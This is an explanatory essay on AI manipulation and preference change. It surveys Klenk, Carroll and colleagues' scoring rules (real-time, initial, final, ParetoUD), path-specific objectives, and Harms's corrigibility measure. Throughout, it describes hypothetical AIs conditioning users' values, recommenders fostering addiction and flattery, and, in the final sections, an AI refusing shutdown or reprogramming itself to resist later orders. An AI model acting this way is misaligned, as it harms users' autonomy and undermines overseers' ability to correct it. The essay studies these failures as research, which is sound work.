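In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that manipulation is sometimes in plain view and argues that manipulators are alike in being careless. As the Encyclopedia explains his view, a manipulator uses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do what the manipulator wants. This covers the nagging teenager, who would nag just as hard for a phone he didn't need. Klenk later renamed this feature "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators scheme with great care. One of his examples is sharing fake news to show that you belong to a group. Even if you don't want anyone to believe the story, this counts as indifference because you didn't choose the story to show people reasons.

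An AI can be indifferent in this sense without having a secret plan. The Encyclopedia gives the example of an imagined algorithm that tries out different notifications and page layouts and keeps whatever makes people buy more or stay longer. It may end up using tricks we would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them deliberately. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation when no one intended it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests concentrating on influence that is not accidental, which can include the influence of recommender systems and generative AI. The algorithm's choice of layout is not accidental, because it keeps a layout for the effect it has on people.

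On Klenk's view, announcing the conditioning clearly makes no difference, because praise for opening a video is still no reason to prefer videos to the sea. It also doesn't matter what the person remembers on Friday, because the AI's indifference lay in how it chose its method.

The exercise wish is harder to classify. Suppose the AI coaxes the person into a short run every day until she enjoys running. Enjoyment is a good reason to run, and perhaps she could only have discovered it by running. The AI may therefore be revealing a reason to her, or it may be producing one, as in the conditioning case. Using tricks to get her to run is more clearly manipulative, even if it serves her wish. The Encyclopedia discusses a similar case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her. Irving may have done the right thing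 on balance, but it would have been better to find another way.

### Incentive and intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, study manipulation that no designer planned. They describe four features that a definition might include, without settling on a single definition: whether the AI has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it causes harm.

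In one example of an influence incentive, a recommender system chooses a post that changes the user's state of mind, which affects how he responds to later posts. If training rewards the system only for his response to the present post, it gets no extra reward for changing how he will respond later. But if training adds up the rewards for a long series of posts, the system can get more reward by making him easier to please. The influence incentive therefore depends on the optimisation horizon. A recommender that optimises over many posts might get someone addicted, which no recommender can do with a single post.

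An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that an AI manipulates, because the system may be too weak or too poorly trained to act on it. An AI can also manipulate without any such incentive in its objective. Language models learn from human writing, some of which is manipulative, and they may imitate it.

Covertness is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Asking on Friday about what happened on Monday would also depend on memory, which can be faulty. Judging harm requires choosing between the person's earlier and later views, which a focus on the manner of influence was supposed to avoid. On one definition Carroll and colleagues discuss, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The conditioned person thinks on Friday that she is better off,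 but on Monday she would have disagreed.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to an AI when people can understand its behaviour as the result of planning towards some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. Their co-author Henry Ashton had earlier proposed that an AI intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This definition misses some delayed effects. An AI that never hears from the person after Monday can't observe what she wants on Friday, so under this definition it can't intend that result, even if it foresees it accurately.

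*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines the outcomes an agent intends as those that provide its reason for choosing its policy. This corrects a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could intend outcomes it had no influence over and fail to intend the ones it was acting for. One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that shows videos to a user who may fall asleep. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends him to watch only when he falls asleep, because that is the best outcome its policy could have.

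We could test why the AI praises the person by ensuring that she will love videos by Friday whatever the AI does. If the AI then stops praising her and does something else, it was praising her to make her love videos. If it carries on, it has some other reason, such as keeping her in the conversation.

### Knowing the effect without aiming at it

In September 1983, a Soviet officer called Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles and decided not to pass it on. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* describes an imagined version of the story in which he ate porridge that morning and would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs. The effect of breakfast on his decision does not by itself threaten his freedom. But if someone gave him porridge in order to produce that decision, it looks like manipulation, even though his breakfast and his choice are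 the same.

Suppose Petrov has an AI butler that can predict how breakfast affects his decisions. It must either feed him or let him go hungry, and each option will affect what he decides. According to the essay, it would be foolish to keep the butler ignorant of these effects, but the butler should not take them into account when it chooses what to serve. One reader objected that a well-designed AI ought to serve the porridge if that prevents a nuclear war, and that we already hire therapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate us into becoming better. The reply was that saving the world is a clear exception, but that some people value a certain level of non-manipulation.

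Applied to values, the proposal is that an AI may inform a person but must not optimise for what she ends up wanting. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a way to build this into an AI's objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if the AI should not use it as a means to an end, and a person's preferences are an example. In the conditioning, what the AI does on Monday can affect the person's rating on Friday by two paths:

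the AI's act → what she gets → her rating

the AI's act → her values → her rating

A path-specific objective keeps the first path and cuts the second at the link between the AI's act and the person's values. It scores the AI as if nothing it did could change those values. Suppose the AI can either arrange a cheap trip to the sea, which the person would score 7 by her Monday values, or make her love videos and then supply them.

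| The AI's plan | Her rating on Friday | Score with the second path cut |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the cheap trip | 7 | 7 |
| Make her love videos, then supply them | 9 | 2 |

An AI trained on her actual rating would choose the videos. With the second path cut, the AI arranges the trip instead, because the videos are worth only 2 by the values she had before it interfered. It can still predict accurately that a week of praise would change her, but it gets no credit for the change.

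Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world. An agent can take a long route for a small reward or a short route that a person is blocking. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. But if it finds the person already in the river, it takes the short route, so it does better than an agent that never uses that route.

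Cutting the path removes the AI's reason to change the person's values, but doesn't give it a reason to leave them alone. In one version of the simulation, the agent sometimes acted at random, and when it barged into the person by accident, it then took the short route. Similarly, an AI that changed someone's tastes by accident would then supply whatever she now liked.

The shield shows another gap. The person asked the AI to protect her values from a propagandist, but a score that holds her values fixed is the same whether or not the AI blocks him. The AI's developers would have to reward it for carrying out her request. If they rewarded it for what her values were on Friday, it would be optimising for what she ends up wanting, which the proposal forbids.

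### Would anyone have ended up there?

An observer can sometimes detect an aim without looking inside the AI, by asking whether it would have steered any listener to the same result. Turner's example of the shopper who ends up with blue shoes, whatever he liked beforehand, suggests this test, and a reader of Byrnes's essay proposed it as the difference between counsel and manipulation. If an AI aims to get people to choose pink ponies, it will find arguments that work on a listener who hates horses and others that work on a listener who likes manly colours. An observer can then predict where the conversation will end without knowing who is listening, which isn't possible with honest counsel because the result depends on the listener.

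This resembles goal revelation, and we can measure it in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 kinds of listener, all equally common, each with a different favourite. A listener's result carries 10 bits of information about which kind of listener she was if everyone ends up with her favourite, and none if everyone ends up with pink ponies. The same reader imagined an AI that lets people lean towards either pink ponies or magenta mermaids and then manipulates them the rest of the way. If the listeners split evenly between the two, the result carries 1 bit, so people have a little influence over the outcome, but far less than they would with real counsel.

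The test gives sensible results for the conditioning, where everyone ends up wanting videos, and for the shield, where each person keeps the values she already had. But it can also classify telling the truth as manipulation. Someone responded to the blue-shoes example with a shopkeeper who says that only blue shoes are in stock. He may be manipulating his customers, or his statement may be true. Good advice also sometimes leads people to the same choice, as when everyone who hears that a bridge is out decides not to drive over it.

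Varied results don't prove that the AI isn't manipulating people, either. If flattery works only on lonely listeners, the results vary with listeners' weak points instead of their values. An AI that steered each listener to the shoes she liked least would even get a perfect score for information, as the lift with the rewired buttons did. So the test has to check that each listener's result fits her own values and circumstances.

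Another critic pointed out that a good enough manipulator could interfere with our ability to imagine what other listeners would have done. The person who suggested the blue-shoes test replied that he meant it as a way to think about manipulation and did not claim it would withstand unlimited attempts to break it. The test is more practical for AI systems because developers can put the same AI in front of thousands of simulated listeners, which nobody can do with Irving.

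### The teacher who wants you to understand

Byrnes thinks the proposal to have an AI inform people without caring what they end up wanting matches our intuitions well, because we trace a person's choices either to her own free will or to somebody else's. But he rejects it because it would get in the way of teaching. In his view, the most important use of a very capable AI will be to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. Nobody can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices where the listener is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. This planning is optimisation, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it is partly aimed at what the listener will end up wanting.

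An AI with no preference about what the person believed after the lesson would have no reason to correct her when she misunderstood an argument. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as an excess of influence, and the opposite vice as holding back when one should speak up, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. A rule against aiming at people's beliefs could lead an AI to hold back in this way.

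One reader suggested letting the AI aim at understanding but not at agreement. If the AI discovered strong evidence that another AI system was misaligned, it would make sure that people fully understood it. If they understood the evidence and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to work around the prejudice. Schools do something like this when they grade students on how well they explain a theory, whether or not they accept it.

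This reply answers much of Byrnes's objection, but a teacher can easily slip from aiming at understanding to aiming at agreement. When a student rejects a proof, the teacher reasonably suspects she hasn't understood it, and a teacher who is sure of a weaker argument may treat every objection the same way. Another reader noticed that a devoted conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and can't tell that he isn't a helpful teacher. Aiming only at understanding at least limits the harm, since a listener can fully understand a conspiracy theory and still reject it. But understanding can itself change a listener's values, as with Harms's stories about pigs, even if the AI never aims to change them.

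A different reply would let AIs influence beliefs only in certain ways, most of which don't involve planning far ahead. The reader who proposed it imagined an AI helping a company write its model spec, the document describing how its AIs should behave. The AI could explain the considerations people asked about, but would not choose its explanations for their effect on the finished document. If it feared that the document was heading for a mistake, it would leave a note giving its reasons rather than quietly frame the discussion to get a different result. The proposal also lets an AI sometimes plan further ahead, if it does so openly and doesn't push hard. The reader admitted that these restrictions would make the AI's help somewhat worse.

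Openness would also help with Petrov's breakfast. A reader suggested that the AI butler could consider the effects of porridge as long as it told Petrov what they were, so that he could resist them if he wanted to. This works less well as the AI comes to understand more than he does, since there may be too much to explain.

Short-range aims are especially useful against delayed manipulation, because an AI that counts no consequences after a conversation has no reason to plan what the person will want later. But an AI teacher with this aim also has no reason to help her remember the lesson, and might do best by giving her a pleasant feeling of having understood. To prevent this, developers could let the AI count what she has learned a week later and make it tell her that this is its aim, while still giving it no credit for changes in what she wants.

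### Drift that nobody aimed at

A person's values can also change a great deal without anyone intending it. Suppose she gives a weekend by the sea a score of 9 and a weekend of videos a score of 2. Every evening she asks an AI for something to watch, and it honestly recommends a good video. The AI considers only that evening, hides nothing and has no view about what she should like. Each evening, the convenience lowers her score for the sea by 0.01 and raises her score for videos by 0.01. The gap of 7 closes by 0.02 a day, so after 350 days she likes them equally, and she soon prefers the videos.

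None of the evening recommendations bypassed her reason, tricked her or pressured her. A path-specific objective would not prevent the change, since the AI was never rewarded for it. Even the any-listener test would pass each evening's conversation, because the AI recommends different videos to different people. Over a year, the test might flag a problem if people who began with very different tastes all ended up on the sofa. But it would then be measuring results, and working out how much of the drift the AI caused would require knowing how those people's tastes would have changed without it.

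Byrnes worries that the same problem could affect whole societies. He imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. It might never break a norm, yet gradually and unintentionally shift the norms until they permitted a world devoted only to producing pleasure. He isn't sure that the AI's more virtuous side would notice the pattern and object. He observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly keep doing it, and call it counsel, inspiration or leadership. An AI might describe its own influence just as kindly, so its sincere belief that it isn't manipulating anyone would offer little protection.

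Philosophers who don't think manipulation requires intent have one way to assign responsibility for drift. The Encyclopedia mentions that one could call an algorithm manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to avoid manipulative effects. In the first year, the makers of the video recommender may not have known how a year of convenience would affect people's weekends. Once they have that year's data, they can no longer say they didn't foresee the effect.

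## Scoring the result by earlier or later preferences

Over a year of an AI's evening recommendations, a person can go from wanting to spend time at the sea to wanting to stay on the sofa, without the AI doing anything wrong on any single evening. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to the result, though the person herself may like it. To score the result, we have to decide whether to use her earlier or later preferences.

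Carroll and colleagues, who raised this question with their example of Alice and her diet, built a mathematical model to compare eight scoring rules. Four count only the next moment, depend on how the person would have developed without the AI, or treat one evaluation as the correct one. The other four use the person's evaluation at each moment, her initial evaluation, her final evaluation, or every evaluation she could come to hold.

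### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

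Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a whole family of them. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- *S*, the states of the world
- *Θ*, the ways in which the person might evaluate things
- *A*, the AI's actions
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*
- *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that a person with evaluation *θ* gives to that step

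An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Any evaluation can also apply as a score to any step, including steps when the person holds a different evaluation. This lets the model represent someone who objects today to being happily deceived tomorrow.

Carroll and colleagues call *θ* a cognitive state, and it includes anything that affects how a person scores a step, such as values, beliefs, moods and hunger. They define it this broadly because current methods for learning what people want pick up all of these together. For instance, these methods may count clicks on clickbait as a preference for it. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a new belief as a change of reward function, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two. A person who learns that the shop is closed may thus count as having a new *θ*, although only her plans have changed.

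If one policy is best by every evaluation the person could come to hold, the AI can follow it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose a rule for scoring the whole sequence of events. They can't derive the rule from the mathematics, but once they have chosen one, they can turn the problem back into an ordinary one with fixed rewards by including the history so far in the description of each state.

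### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook at the next step. His scores for each step are as follows:

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
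| Altered Bob | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such things, even if he later comes to enjoy them, while the altered Bob wants it always to show them, even if he later loses interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that Bob starts with his original outlook and the AI acts three times. The totals depend on whose scores we use:

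| Whose scores we use | Nothing, three times | Conspiracy theories, three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

### Preferences at each moment

The top row comes from the rule that Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*, which adds up Σ *R*_*θt*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where *θt* is the evaluation the person holds at step *t*. The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems to be the right judge of it. But Bob's total for the conspiracy theories is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him. With only two steps, it would have left him alone, because converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone 20. With a hundred steps, the totals would be 9,800 and 1,000. The original Bob's objection counts only once, because every later step uses the converted Bob's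 evaluation.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning over many steps nearly follow this rule. Their reward is usually engagement, such as a click, and users click on what they want at that moment.

A defender of the rule could accept the result and say that perhaps the AI should convert Bob, since he is much happier as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this relies on two disputed assumptions. The first is that a person's good is the sum of the good of separate moments, and the second is that the scores given by his different selves are on the same scale. They admit that all of their own rules use sums, so they mainly object to the second assumption.

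The original Bob could also give conversion a lower score to reflect how bad he thinks it is, but this would not reliably prevent it. At −200, he would prevent it over three steps, because the total would be 0 with conversion and 30 without it. Over four steps, the totals would be 100 and 40, so he would have to lower his score again. And if he may adjust his score to get his way, so may the altered Bob, and neither has any reason to stop.

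Another of the paper's examples shows that the rule can favor influencing a person even when her original and altered selves both prefer that the AI do nothing. Suppose that her original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her altered self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, doing nothing gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influencing her gives the higher total because her altered self scores both options higher. Since her two selves agree, this example is especially strong evidence that summing over moments can fail to respect what a person wants.

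### Initial preferences

The obvious fix is to score every outcome by the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI then gains nothing from making him easier to please, and in the example it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues think developers do something similar when they learn a model of what a person wants and then train an AI to pursue it over long simulated conversations.

The good result for Bob depends on his starting with a sensible outlook. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, the AI would score highest under the same rule by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would score highest by bringing him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot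 may then encourage those patterns, even though he would have come to question them on his own.

Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from new experiences. The paper describes a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person initially enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing any task makes her like it more. Under the initial rule, the robot has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise their score in the game, because she might come to like handling onions. Scoring each moment by her preferences at that moment gives the robot a reason to push her toward onions instead. Each soup needs three onions and only one delivery, so a person who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. The robot might therefore block the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

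*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an AI that learns only from a person's past preferences gives no weight to her future selves, and may prevent the experiences through which she would have grown. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to past preferences left the population worse off. The paper suggests that an AI could offset some of this by quickly updating its understanding of the user. That should help while her preferences are still changing on their own. It helps much less after lock-in, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because an AI that has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist will get the same answer when it asks him again.

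The initial rule doesn't reliably stop the AI from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. By Derek's initial evaluation, the AI should get him to write poetry and keep him writing it permanently. That evaluation gives the AI no reason to make him hate poetry, but making him a poet has that effect.

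Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure, though they say readers may disagree with their verdicts. One could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway, so an AI that helps him is taking him seriously. That justifies getting him started, but it is a much weaker justification for pushing him on year after year when he wants to stop. The initial rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

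The paper also includes a less plausible example in which the AI can satisfy a person only by changing him. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his initial evaluation, this is a complete success, because his score rises from −1 to 0. But the anxious Charlie gives the same two units a score of −5, because he is now missing a higher target and worrying about it.

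Sometimes, though, people want an AI to follow their initial preferences. Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, which is reasonable for someone who expects to be tempted. But her doctor might later discover that the food never caused her health problems. Because *θ* includes beliefs, an AI that sticks to her initial evaluation may then keep refusing her based on a mistake she has since corrected.

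### Final preferences

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the final self score everything. But in Bob's case, this gives the AI even more reason to convert him. The altered Bob gives all three steps +100, including the one the original Bob hated. Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at the time at least records his original objection, while scoring by his final preferences leaves it out. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns the AI 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

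Alice's assistant had roughly this kind of objective. It was free to soothe away her worries about her health because she would no longer have them when she came to judge it. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this objective and the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People compare finished answers after reading them, so an answer can earn a good rating by changing the reader's mind. They think this may help explain why models flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should. The resemblance is loose, and they say it depends on how one divides a conversation into steps and on some idealised assumptions about the raters.

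Nudges raise a similar problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's objection that a nudge can lead to an experience that changes someone's values, so that she approves of the nudge only because of the change. He points out that even a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass Thaler and Sunstein's test if we apply it afterwards.

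Under the final rule, the AI scores highest by making Derek a poet at every step except the last and then letting him stop. His old ambition returns once he has stopped, so he looks back with approval on all the poetry he hated writing. Scoring each moment would have protected him, because his −10 as a miserable poet would have counted at every step.

An AI could also benefit from choosing when a person's later preferences are measured. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models can temporarily shift people's value priorities, so a person might judge the result differently at the end of a chat than she would the next morning. A developer who collects ratings at the end of each conversation is measuring preferences when the AI's influence is most recent.

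### Influence that every self accepts

Each of these rules lets one self overrule another. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a rule under which the AI may influence a person only if all of her possible selves are at least as well off as they would be with no AI. A policy *π* is *unambiguously desirable* if

*EU*_*θ*(*π*) ≥ *EU*_*θ*(*π*_noop), for every *θ* in *Θ*

Here *π*_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and *EU*_*θ* is the expected total when we use the single evaluation *θ* throughout. The AI must choose, from the policies that pass, one that it could not improve by one evaluation without making it worse by another. Economists call such a choice Pareto efficient, so the paper names the rule *ParetoUD*. The rule resembles Alex Turner's test of whether switching on an AI leaves anyone worse off, except that it uses the evaluations the person could come to hold.

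The rule never adds one self's scores to another's, so neither Bob gains anything by exaggerating his scores. It also extends Pettigrew's suggestion that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that the nudge is good for them.

The only permitted policy for Bob is to do nothing. The original Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300, compared with 30 for inaction, and his objection is enough to rule them out. The same holds if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and asks for more. Doing nothing loses that Bob 300 points by his own scoring, but inaction is the rule's baseline and doesn't need his approval. Derek's AI must also do nothing, since the unhappy poet would rather not have become one.

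The rule does allow some influence. In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the AI chose, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rank staying undecided last. The rule therefore lets the AI choose either career. If the AI's makers had a contract with a cookery school, the AI could persuade everyone in Taylor's position to become a cook without breaking the rule. The rule also doesn't cover how the AI persuades people.

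Charlie's case is more troubling, because ParetoUD also permits the AI to frighten him. The original Charlie prefers two units of water to one. So does the anxious Charlie, because two is closer to his target of three, and so does an even more anxious Charlie with a target of four. Charlie prefers more water under every evaluation, but he used to score his day at −1 and now scores it at −5. The rule permits this because it uses each evaluation only to compare amounts of water, not to compare being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people score the change from one evaluation to another, so that Charlie could express a preference for staying calm even if it meant being thirsty.

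The rule usually errs toward caution, and they acknowledge that in many settings the AI could do nothing. They add that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran suggest a looser constraint that caps how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that the AI could produce, including selves that nobody would want it to produce. Oddly, an AI that is better at changing people may do less, because it can produce more kinds of self that could object.

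### The same numbers with another story

The original Bob has so far seemed the better judge, but Carroll and colleagues tell a second story to show why his case doesn't justify favouring the earlier self whenever the selves disagree. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gets her moving, and once energised she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the AI to nudge her even on days when she is tired and won't welcome it.

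Diana's case has the same scores as Bob's, and the AI's actions have the same effects, so the two problems are mathematically identical. Any rule based only on the mathematics must therefore give the same answer for both. Either the AI gets Diana off the couch and also converts Bob to conspiracy theories, or it influences neither of them. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone is using information that isn't in the model.

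Carroll and colleagues' argument requires only one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers, so disputing the verdict on Diana doesn't refute it. Perhaps she has good reason to want some peace and the trainer should respect that, and Carroll and colleagues themselves mark the nudge as hard to assess. A better objection is that the model is incomplete. If it matters that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise does people good, the model should include those facts. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but they doubt that developers could ever include everything relevant or get people to express it as scores.

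Giving each self a weight leads to the same difficulty. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change his values. He proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values and choosing on behalf of all of them. One way to apply this to Bob is to give his original self weight *w* and his altered self weight 1 − *w*. Over three steps, the conspiracy theories score −300*w* + 300(1 − *w*) and doing nothing scores 30*w* − 300(1 − *w*). The AI should leave Bob alone only if *w* is more than about 0.65, so with equal weights it should convert him.

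Diana's threshold is also about 0.65. To protect Bob and still get Diana moving, we would have to give her tired self less weight than his original self, and justify the difference by how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues also note that the original Bob's scores may already include how much he cares about the wishes of a future conspiracy theorist, in which case weighting that later self again would count those wishes twice. It is also doubtful that a self that exists only because an AI manipulated someone should get any weight.

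### Scoring the grant, the conditioning and the lesson

To apply the four rules to the grant and the conditioning, suppose that without the AI the person would spend the weekend at home. Her scores for the three possible weekends are:

| Weekend | By her Monday values | By her values after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| At home, with no AI | 4 | 4 |
| By the sea, paid for by the grant | 9 | 3 |
| Free videos, after the conditioning | 2 | 9 |

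If we score only the weekend, her preferences at that moment are also her final preferences. Scoring by them gives the same 9 to 9 tie as asking her on Friday whether she is satisfied. An AI that had to count the cost of the trip would choose the videos.

Scoring by her initial preferences gives the better answer here, 9 for the sea and 2 for the videos, and requires no definition of manipulation.

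ParetoUD rules out the conditioning because her Monday self would rather stay at home than watch the videos. But if the AI can condition her, ParetoUD also rules out the grant, because one of the selves she could become loves videos and would rather stay at home than go to the sea, 4 to 3. The AI must then withhold the money to satisfy someone who would exist only if it had manipulated her. We could refuse to count selves that result from manipulation, but then we would have to define manipulation, which ParetoUD was meant to make unnecessary.

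The initial rule handles the lesson less well. Suppose that on Monday the person would score an enjoyable philosophy lesson at 3. If the lesson persuades her to care about future generations, she will give away some of the money she had planned to spend on travel, and her Monday self would score that loss at −5. The persuasive lesson then totals −2. An equally enjoyable lesson that doesn't change her mind totals 3, so the AI scores highest by withholding the strongest arguments. ParetoUD also forbids the persuasive lesson, because by her Monday preferences she would have been better off with no lesson.

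If we score each moment instead, the result depends on how her new concern makes her feel. Worrying about people not yet born might make her unhappy, which would give the AI a reason to avoid the subject, however good the arguments were. The final rule rewards the AI for whichever lesson she ends up rating highest. If she is more grateful for certainty than for balance, the lesson with only the five favourable facts scores higher than the honest one with all ten.

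## Counting only the present, or every moment equally

Max Harms's measure of power was part of a proposal for *corrigible* AIs, which let people correct them, change their goals and shut them down. He first defined the measure for a single choice, then extended it to a longer stretch of life. Over a week, a person's values and actions may differ every day, and someone who gives an AI one order on Monday may give it the opposite order on Saturday. Harms therefore had to decide how much each day should count.

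### One vote a day

He first counted all moments equally:

score = (1/*T*) Σₜ empowermentₜ × similarityₜ

Here *T* is the number of moments, and empowermentₜ is how much the AI adds to her power at moment *t*. The similarity factor runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when her values at that moment match what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

People can care about the past and the future as well as the present, so an order given on Monday still affects everything the AI does afterwards. Harms imagines someone who tells an AI to turn everything into paperclips and then changes his mind. Later orders can at best outweigh the first one, never erase it. Suppose the score covers one week and the person has one garden. She asks for an orchard from Monday to Friday and a lawn on Saturday and Sunday. The orchard wins by five days to two, so on Sunday evening the AI plants trees even though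 she is asking it not to. Harms wasn't sure this permanence was all bad, since an order to do good would also persist if a brain tumour later changed what the person wanted.

Equal weights can also give the AI a reason to keep running when she tells it to stop. Suppose the score covers 100 days, the AI adds 1 unit to her power on each day it runs, and obeying a shutdown order on day 10 adds another 5 units. Shutting down loses her 90 units over the remaining days, so the AI refuses. Evidence that she will never want the AI again makes no difference, because Harms's measure considers every set of values she might have, however unlikely. The AI may refuse to spend resources for the same reason. If she asks on Monday for the money in the grant, it may hold the money back in case she later wants to use it differently.

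### Serving whoever is there now

Harms then proposed giving most of the weight to the present. In the shutdown example, suppose day 10 gets 99% of the weight and the next 90 days share the other 1% equally. Obeying now gains 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 and loses 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the AI shuts down.

The meaning of "the present" is not obvious here, because an AI's policy specifies its action in every situation, whatever the date. Harms treats the policy as a lookup table from what the AI observes to what it does, and requires the same table at every moment. An AI that can't tell Monday from Tuesday must therefore behave the same way on both. To behave differently, it has to work out the day from clocks, memories and other evidence. It gives each moment a probability of being the present, and uses those probabilities as the weights. If it is 95% sure that today is Tuesday, her Tuesday self gets 95%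 of the weight.

Under this approach, if the AI's clock breaks and each of 100 days seems equally likely to be today, the AI returns to the equal weights that Harms had just rejected and again has a reason to refuse a shutdown order. Oddly, her ability to stop the AI would depend partly on how well it can tell the time.

Harms thought attending only to the present might be too extreme. He suggested giving nearby moments a little weight and hoped this might lead the AI to check with the person before acting, though he called this wishful thinking. In another variant, the AI would work mainly to empower the person's present self but would also be penalized for manipulating their past or future selves.

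### Monday's AI and Tuesday's orders

A reader worried that an AI that cares only about what a person wants on Monday would have a reason to reprogram itself that day to keep serving those wishes forever. On Tuesday, it would no longer take the person's orders. If instead the AI cared about nothing that happened after Monday, the reader thought it might be bad at long-range planning and might still reprogram itself.

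Harms first replied that a corrigible AI wouldn't behave this way. It would tell her that tomorrow it might serve tomorrow's version of her, and ask whether she wanted to fix that. If she already knew, it would leave things alone. He then argued that his formula gives the same result. Whether the AI binds itself depends on what it can infer about her from her order, which it judges by considering everyone who might have given the same order. Most people who ask for an orchard would presumably want to be able to change their minds, so the AI should stay open to correction. But if almost everyone who would say "make paperclips" cared about nothing else, the order would imply that the AI should bind itself. Harms agreed that this would be a problem.

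The reader accepted the reply but still doubted that developers could train a competitive AI with only short-term preferences. She also asked what would happen if she gave the AI a long task and wanted to stop it halfway. The AI might prevent her from giving the order to stop, because finishing would better satisfy the wishes behind the original request. Harms's reply about binding also depends on his formula, which he later withdrew.

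Goldstein, a philosopher, suggests changing how the AI treats its own future goals. An AI that maximises only its current goals has a reason to protect them from change. His draft applies Pettigrew's method for people whose values may change. The AI maximises expected satisfaction across its present and future goals, so it can accept new ones. But such an AI might welcome whichever goals were easiest to satisfy, and so do to itself what it does to the person in the conditioning example.

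### How far ahead the AI plans

Giving all the weight to her present self doesn't limit which consequences the AI considers. If on Monday she cares about what happens in ten years, an AI that serves her Monday self has to plan that far ahead. Developers can set a limit directly by shortening the AI's optimisation horizon.

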